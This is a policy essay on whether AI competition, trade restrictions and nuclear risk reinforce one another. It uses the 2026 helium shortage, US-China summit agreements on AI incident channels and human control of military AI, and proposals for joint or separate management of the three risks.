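The war threatened AI most directly through helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers and detect leaks. Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply, as a by-product of natural gas, and exports nearly all of it through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian strikes on Qatar's main gas plant in March cut its annual helium exports by 14%, and repairs may take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. Short-term prices more than doubled, and Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer to expect no more than half its usual amount.

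Taiwan looked especially exposed. Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that the island's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Taiwan also had only 11 days' reserves of liquefied natural gas, which fuels many of its power stations. In mid-March, Tom's Hardware warned in *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* that the blockade was days away from crippling Taiwan's chip industry.

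The chip industry kept working. TSMC, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, said in April that it had several suppliers and a reserve stock. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In October TSMC reported its sixth record quarterly profit in a row, up 68.7% from a year earlier (The Straits Times, 2026, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*).

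Some buyers may have gone short of helium despite TSMC's profits. In March, a Bloomberg analyst predicted that chipmakers would use scarce helium for their most profitable AI chips first. The suppliers of those chips can outbid almost anyone, so a shortage that barely affects AI development may still seriously harm hospitals with MRI scanners or makers of cheaper chips. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) still reported a worldwide shortage.

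China banned helium exports on 10 July, just as fighting resumed in the Gulf. It gave no reason, and the ban covered all destinations (Avcioglu, *China temporarily bans helium exports with immediate effect*, 2026). The ban therefore looks more like a precaution than retaliation against the United States. *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (The Straits Times, 2026) groups the ban with earlier Chinese limits on exports of fuel, fertiliser and sulphuric acid, and notes that Chinese AI companies rely increasingly on domestic chips.

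AI competition probably contributed to China's ban on helium exports. American export controls had made China's chip factories more valuable to Beijing, giving it a stronger reason to keep the gas at home. The ban then passed some of the shortage on to Europe, where Chinese traders had been reselling Russian helium. But the effect was small, and China had restricted exports of other scarce materials with no obvious connection to AI.

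### Where the ring breaks

In the hypothetical loop, AI competition led to trade restrictions, which led to nuclear tension. During the Iran war, the effects ran mostly the other way, then faded. Nuclear fears led to trade disruption, which affected supplies of chip inputs. Armed forces used AI in the war and Iran targeted American data centres in the region, but neither fact shows that nuclear tension made governments compete harder to develop more advanced AI.

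| Link | Ukraine, from 2022 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI competition raises trade restrictions | Little part in the controls on Russia | Probably added to China's reasons for banning helium exports |
| Trade restrictions raise nuclear tension | Putin cited economic measures when he raised the alert level | Unclear; the American blockade coincided with more attacks on ships |
| Nuclear tension raises AI competition | No clear sign | No clear sign |

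The last link is missing from both wars. A supporter of the compounding view could reasonably reply that this link works slowly. Governments that lose faith in arms control may spend more on military AI over a decade, and nine months of war with Iran is far too short to see that. But if the loop is that slow, other events have time to interrupt it.

Iran is also a poor stand-in for a great power. It has no known nuclear weapons and does not compete to build the most advanced AI. A war over Taiwan would involve two nuclear powers that lead the AI race and trade heavily with each other, so links that stayed weak in 2026 might be much stronger.

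The two wars are evidence against a loop so strong and fast that any large shock to trade or nuclear security soon returns larger than it began. They cannot rule out a weak loop, because nobody could pick out an extra 14% among all the other causes of a war or a race.

### Forecasts that join two risks

Forecasters could help by estimating how likely one disaster becomes if another happens first, but they have published few such estimates for nuclear war. In one of the best known, American intelligence agencies estimated in autumn 2022 that Russia would be about 50% likely to use a nuclear weapon if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops around Kherson, according to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024). Russia withdrew those troops in November, so nobody can check the forecast. Méjean's estimate of how tariffs affect the risk of war is also conditional, but it comes from a model rather than forecasters.

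Conditional forecasts about trade and chips are easier to check. In July the IEA warned that a broader recovery in oil supply depended on a quick end to the renewed fighting. The fighting continued and prices rose sharply until early October, but supply then recovered anyway. ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026) reports that in April the bank UBS expected spending on AI to be insulated from the war unless the conflict dragged on. It did, and TSMC's third-quarter revenue was still 50.9% higher than a year earlier.

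Both forecasts underestimated how well companies would adapt, as did the March warning about Taiwan. Three examples from one war are not enough to show that experts are usually too pessimistic about such links. The examples also concern markets, where companies had months to find new routes and suppliers, while a president facing a missile warning would have far less time to respond.

An accurate conditional forecast can wrongly suggest that one event causes another. In the invented shared-cause example at the start, a forecaster would be right to say that nuclear war was more than three times as likely in a year when trade collapsed, even though the collapses caused no wars.

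A better question would therefore specify why trade collapsed. Experts could estimate the chance of nuclear use in a year when a huge volcanic eruption closes major ports, and again in a year when the United States and China deliberately stop trading. If the first estimate is close to the ordinary risk and the second is much higher, the experts are worried mainly about the hostility behind the break, or about what each side would infer from it. If both are high, they think the loss of trade is itself dangerous. Their answers would still be opinions, but they would address the disagreement between the shared-cause and compounding views.

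### Too few disasters to compare

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record fits the shared-cause and compounding views almost equally well. If nuclear war had an average chance of 1% a year, as in the shared-cause example, 81 years without one would happen about 44% of the time. At the compounding example's average of 1.09%, it would happen about 41% of the time.

Even a much longer record would hardly help to distinguish a shared cause from compounding. If trade collapsed in 1% of years, a thousand years would contain about ten collapses. The chance that none of those ten years contained a nuclear war would be 72% in the shared-cause example and 35% in the compounding one, so the absence of a war would favour a shared cause by only about two to one.

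The world would not stay the same for a thousand years. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) argues that the risk of nuclear war should not be expressed as a frequency, because the first use of a nuclear weapon and the reaction to it would change the chance of another. He also finds that experts' estimates of the risk differ widely and all rest on intuition or very simple analysis.

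Researchers can learn something from near misses because they are more common than wars. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo after American ships dropped depth charges. Soviet procedures required three officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to surface instead. The incident became public only in 2002.

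A researcher comparing trade and nuclear near misses in 1990 would have left out the one Scouras considers perhaps the most serious, and governments may be hiding others. Near misses also tend to happen when rivalry is intense, which is when governments restrict trade, so a simple count of near misses, like a count of wars, can't separate the effect of trade restrictions from the effect of rivalry.

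### Evidence that could separate the views

Shocks unrelated to great-power rivalry offer the best test of the two views. The table suggests which data researchers could examine after each one.

| Shock from outside the rivalry | Data to examine afterwards | Shared-cause view expects | Compounding view expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake closes a major chip or mineral supplier | Nuclear alerts, missile tests and use of hotlines | Little change | More alerts and fewer contacts |
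| Researchers find a much cheaper way to train AI | Export-licence refusals and new trade controls | Little change | More refusals and controls |
| India and Pakistan have a nuclear scare over Kashmir | American and Chinese AI budgets, and the time companies spend on safety tests | Little change | Bigger budgets and shorter tests |

The order of events does not by itself show that one caused another. Rivalry might lead to tariffs within weeks and new missiles only after years, which would make the tariffs look like the cause of the missiles. Studying the effects of an outside shock avoids this problem because rivalry did not cause the shock.

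The case of DeepSeek's R1 comes close to fitting the second row. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released this unusually cheap model, the US government began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. This fits the claim that AI progress leads to trade restrictions. But the government also announced tariffs on most of the world that month, so trade policy was hardening for other reasons too. To separate the causes, a researcher would need officials' internal papers or a week-by-week comparison of licence decisions for AI chips and similar goods.

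Data on recovery would help measure how strong each link is. Customs records already show how quickly Taiwan replaced Qatari helium. Corresponding figures on prices, stocks and cancelled orders would show whether smaller chipmakers and hospitals went without helium. If replacing a lost supplier took longer in each new crisis, that would support the claim that trade shocks are becoming more dangerous. The neon shortage of 2022 and the helium shortage of 2026 offer a first comparison.

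Some of the most important data are secret. Armed forces keep records of alerts and false alarms, and AI companies know how long they tested each model and why they released it when they did. Without those records, researchers can trace a shock in detail through oil and chip markets but not through a military command or an AI laboratory.

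## Whether the three should be managed together

Governments have to organise their work on AI, nuclear weapons and trade long before anyone opens the military and company records that could settle how the three affect one another. Most divide the work among separate ministries and negotiating teams. Someone who thinks the three compound one another would want those teams to plan together, and perhaps to negotiate together too. A government can plan jointly without negotiating jointly, for example by studying how a chip ban might affect nuclear risk while refusing to discuss chips and warheads in the same talks.

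### One decision under three views

Suppose the US government is considering a new limit on chip exports to China. On the compounding view, the officials drafting it should first ask military planners how China might respond around Taiwan, and ask AI specialists whether the limit would slow the development of dangerous systems or hide it. On the shared-cause view, the most important question is whether Beijing will see the limit as a sign of growing hostility, and the president should spend more time on relations with Xi Jinping than on the wording of any export rule. On the separate-risks view, the Commerce Department should judge the limit by whether it keeps chips from the wrong buyers at a reasonable cost, and leave preventing war to people trained for it.

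The Federation of American Scientists recommends more coordination across these fields. It observes that economic officials tend to focus on AI's effects on productivity and competitiveness, while national security officials focus on strategic stability. Regular contact could help them notice effects that neither group is responsible for monitoring. It would also take up the time of nuclear and AI specialists, who are scarce in most governments.

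Joint planning has a clearer advantage in a crisis. If American officers found an unknown AI agent in their missile-warning network, they might not be able to tell whether it was an accident, a crime or the start of an attack. If AI incidents and military crises had separate channels, the officers would have to guess which one to use before calling Beijing. They could also have difficulty finding the right person to call. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, pointed out in September that most governments have no AI department to contact, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

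### What linking issues gains and costs

Bargaining across issues can produce agreements that separate negotiations on each issue would not. Suppose, with invented figures, that looser Chinese mineral controls would benefit the United States by 6 and harm China by 4, while an American tariff cut would benefit China by 6 and harm the United States by 4. Neither government would make its concession without getting something in return, but if they exchange concessions, each gains 2.

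Adding another issue can also ruin the deal. Suppose China also asks for advanced chips, which would gain China 5 but lose the United States 9 in security. The United States would then lose 7 (6 − 4 − 9) and China would gain 7 (6 − 4 + 5). No side payment could leave both better off, so negotiators do better to leave the chips out.

Linking the three issues is riskier for crisis channels than for bargains. Suppose two governments have separate channels for AI, nuclear weapons and trade, and a dispute over each issue has a 20% chance of shutting its channel in a given year. If the channels are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If a dispute over any one issue shuts all three, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real channels are never fully independent, because a serious enough quarrel threatens all of them at once. Between the United States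 and China, such a quarrel is usually about Taiwan.

### Talks that stopped over Taiwan

In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks with the United States. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, their first in almost five years. China's Foreign Ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had spoiled the political atmosphere the talks needed. The US State Department replied that China was copying Russia, which had also refused to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with Washington.

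It is hard to say how much harm the suspension did. The White House had already complained that China showed little interest in its proposals for reducing nuclear risk, so Beijing may have used Taiwan as a reason to leave talks it did not want. The suspension achieved little as leverage, since the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan.

China has also tied an emergency communication channel to the dispute over Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards. The suspension came when an accident between the two forces was more likely than usual, because China was holding large military exercises around Taiwan that month.

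The United States cannot keep the issues separate on its own, because either side can link them. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi warned Trump that Washington must "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid setbacks in the relationship, according to The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’*.

### The September 2026 summit

Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026 is a more encouraging case. The White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the same White House statement included trade results: better tariff treatment for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, new boards for trade and investment, and Chinese purchases of at least 10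 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028.

China described much the same package as an eight-point consensus. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that it included the AI dialogue, the incident channel, the $30 billion tariff arrangement and an extension of earlier trade agreements. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording on "super intelligence" but did not adopt it. The Chinese statement also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

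The AI agreement partly grew out of trade talks. A few days before the summit, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators had discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, worked on the incident channel in the preparatory meetings. Trade officials already knew their counterparts and met regularly, so the AI talks did not need new diplomats. But neither government has said it gave up anything on trade to get the AI dialogue. The summit is therefore evidence that the two subjects can advance together, but much weaker evidence that concessions on one secured progress on the other.

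American negotiators also kept some issues separate. Greer said that advanced chips were not part of the negotiations and called them the "crown jewels of American technology". Trump said he did not want to open up American AI to China while the United States was leading, and ruled out slowing its development. He did raise three-way nuclear arms control with China and Russia at the summit, Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports, but did not secure any talks.

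The follow-up has been uneven. A working group of military officials from the two countries first met to discuss crisis communication on 2–3 November. The trade board met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that Chinese rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the 2025 trade war. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised.

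The AI dialogue has produced less so far. In a speech summarised in UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, Bessent said in November that the two countries planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether officials have held a formal session since September. The Korea Times interpreted the promised November exchange as the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. The incident channel had no start date when the White House announced it, and the Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the two sides had not specified which incidents would justify its use or what information they would share.

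After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) quotes him as saying that competition over AI would not affect this. The Chinese account is vaguer. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports that Xinhua quoted Xi as saying only that the countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent's version covers more than the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, but its scope depends on what counts as a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

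The AI talks have so far continued despite the new American limits on renting chips abroad. If the trade truce lapses in January without a replacement, that will be a harder test of the incident channel.

### Combining AI and nuclear measures

China has long refused to negotiate nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The three presidents' declaration in Shenzhen promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on reductions. The text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), puts nuclear weapons last of four points, after UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. Combining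 these subjects gave the leaders a document to sign but brought them no closer to arms control.

Perry World House proposes a narrower combination that covers AI in nuclear systems. It suggests that governments may find this easier to agree on than either nuclear weapons or AI alone, and it has started a project to identify suitable measures. It hopes that growing interest in making AI safer can help stalled nuclear diplomacy. China might also be more willing to take part, because it would negotiate as one of the two leading countries in AI rather than as the junior power in nuclear arms control.

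Private companies develop much of the AI technology, which makes agreements harder to enforce. But Perry World House sees an advantage in this, because companies' testing practices are already partly public. Two governments could, for example, promise to meet a published testing standard before using AI in early-warning systems, without describing those systems to each other.

The events of 2024 give the proposal some support. Four months after China suspended the nuclear talks, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries thus made progress on AI and nuclear weapons together while talks on nuclear weapons alone were blocked. But the statement required neither country to change anything, which may have made it easier to agree on, whatever its subject. The September 2026 summit also produced an agreement on AI incidents with no nuclear element,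 so there is little sign that AI is harder to discuss alone.

Limits on AI in nuclear systems may be harder to verify than limits on the weapons themselves. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but neither can show what software an officer consults in a command bunker. Perry World House acknowledges other obstacles, including governments' wish to keep their options open while a technology is new. Its proposal looks most useful for promises that each side would want to keep anyway, such as not letting software order a launch.

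### Attention and emergency powers

One objection to joint management is that it spreads attention too thinly. Three risks have six possible one-way links, which a small team could study. The fourteen global stresses that Lawrence and colleagues list have 182 (14 × 13), and most of those links probably matter little. A minister who tries to follow them all may neglect a job that prevents disasters, such as replacing an old radar or inspecting a chip shipment. This makes Andreas Kluth's advice to pick one crisis and work on it appealing.

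Supporters of joint management can reply that they need to study only the links that might change a decision. A nuclear planner does not need to know about soybean tariffs, but does need to know whether a trade ban would leave a rival thinking it had nothing more to lose. Supporters can also point out that specialists already miss risks. For instance, American planners who want to connect conventional and nuclear communications may improve one system while making the other more vulnerable.

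The other objection is that if a government declares AI, nuclear weapons and trade a single emergency, it can use the danger of nuclear war to justify almost any control over business or information. Governments do stretch emergency laws. In 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over trade deficits and used a 1977 law to put tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorise the tariffs.

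The tariff case also shows that a government can claim emergency powers over trade alone, so managing the risks separately would not remove the temptation to claim them. But the danger is greater with a combined crisis because, unlike a war or a pandemic, it has no clear end. Competition over AI may last for decades, and emergency powers based on it could last as long. Hotlines, safety tests and grain stores need no emergency powers, and governments can fund them through ordinary budgets, with the usual scrutiny from legislatures and courts.

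### Measures all three views support

Crisis hotlines make sense on every view of how the three risks are related, because they can stop trouble in one area from spreading, help rivals avoid misreading each other, and prevent accidents within a single field. Supporters of the separate-risks view would add only that governments should agree to keep hotlines open during other disputes. The difficulty is that the other government may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

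Human control over nuclear use has equally broad support, because an unintended launch would be a disaster whether or not trade or rivalry played a part. To put that promise into practice, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that software in systems close to nuclear weapons be independently reviewed, that records be kept of what it did, and that tests be run of how people use it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order* calls for near-term steps to reduce nuclear danger. The organisation also promotes "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear-armed state examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use. A country can carry out such a review alone, so a dispute over Taiwan need not prevent it.

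Food reserves are also useful whatever cuts off supplies. The world's cereal stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's consumption. In the smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled, crop production fell by about 7%, so existing stocks could cover the shortfall for about four years if governments shared them. In the largest, the calories from crops fell by about 90% within three to four years, and the same stocks would last only about four months. China holds more than half of the world's stocks by American estimates, so importing countries cannot assume that the grain would reach them. They would do best to build reserves after good harvests, because buying in a shortage raises prices for everyone else.

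The views disagree more about measures that would change how governments make decisions.

| Measure | Compounding view | Shared-cause view | Separate-risks view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Support | Support | Support, if kept apart from other disputes |
| Human control of nuclear use | Support | Support | Support |
| Food reserves | Support | Support | Support |
| A nuclear-risk review before major trade restrictions | Support | Little use, unless the restriction adds to hostility | Oppose |
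| Putting a political settlement ahead of work on each risk | Not enough alone | Support | Oppose |
| A rule against trading concessions between the three areas | Oppose | Little use | Support |

A nuclear-risk review would take fairly little work, since officials could limit it to restrictions on nuclear-armed rivals and skip ordinary tariff changes. It would still delay some decisions, and reviewers would have to estimate an effect that no one has measured. A political settlement between Washington and Beijing could bring much larger benefits, but a government would take a serious risk if it waited for one before repairing its warning systems or filling its grain stores.
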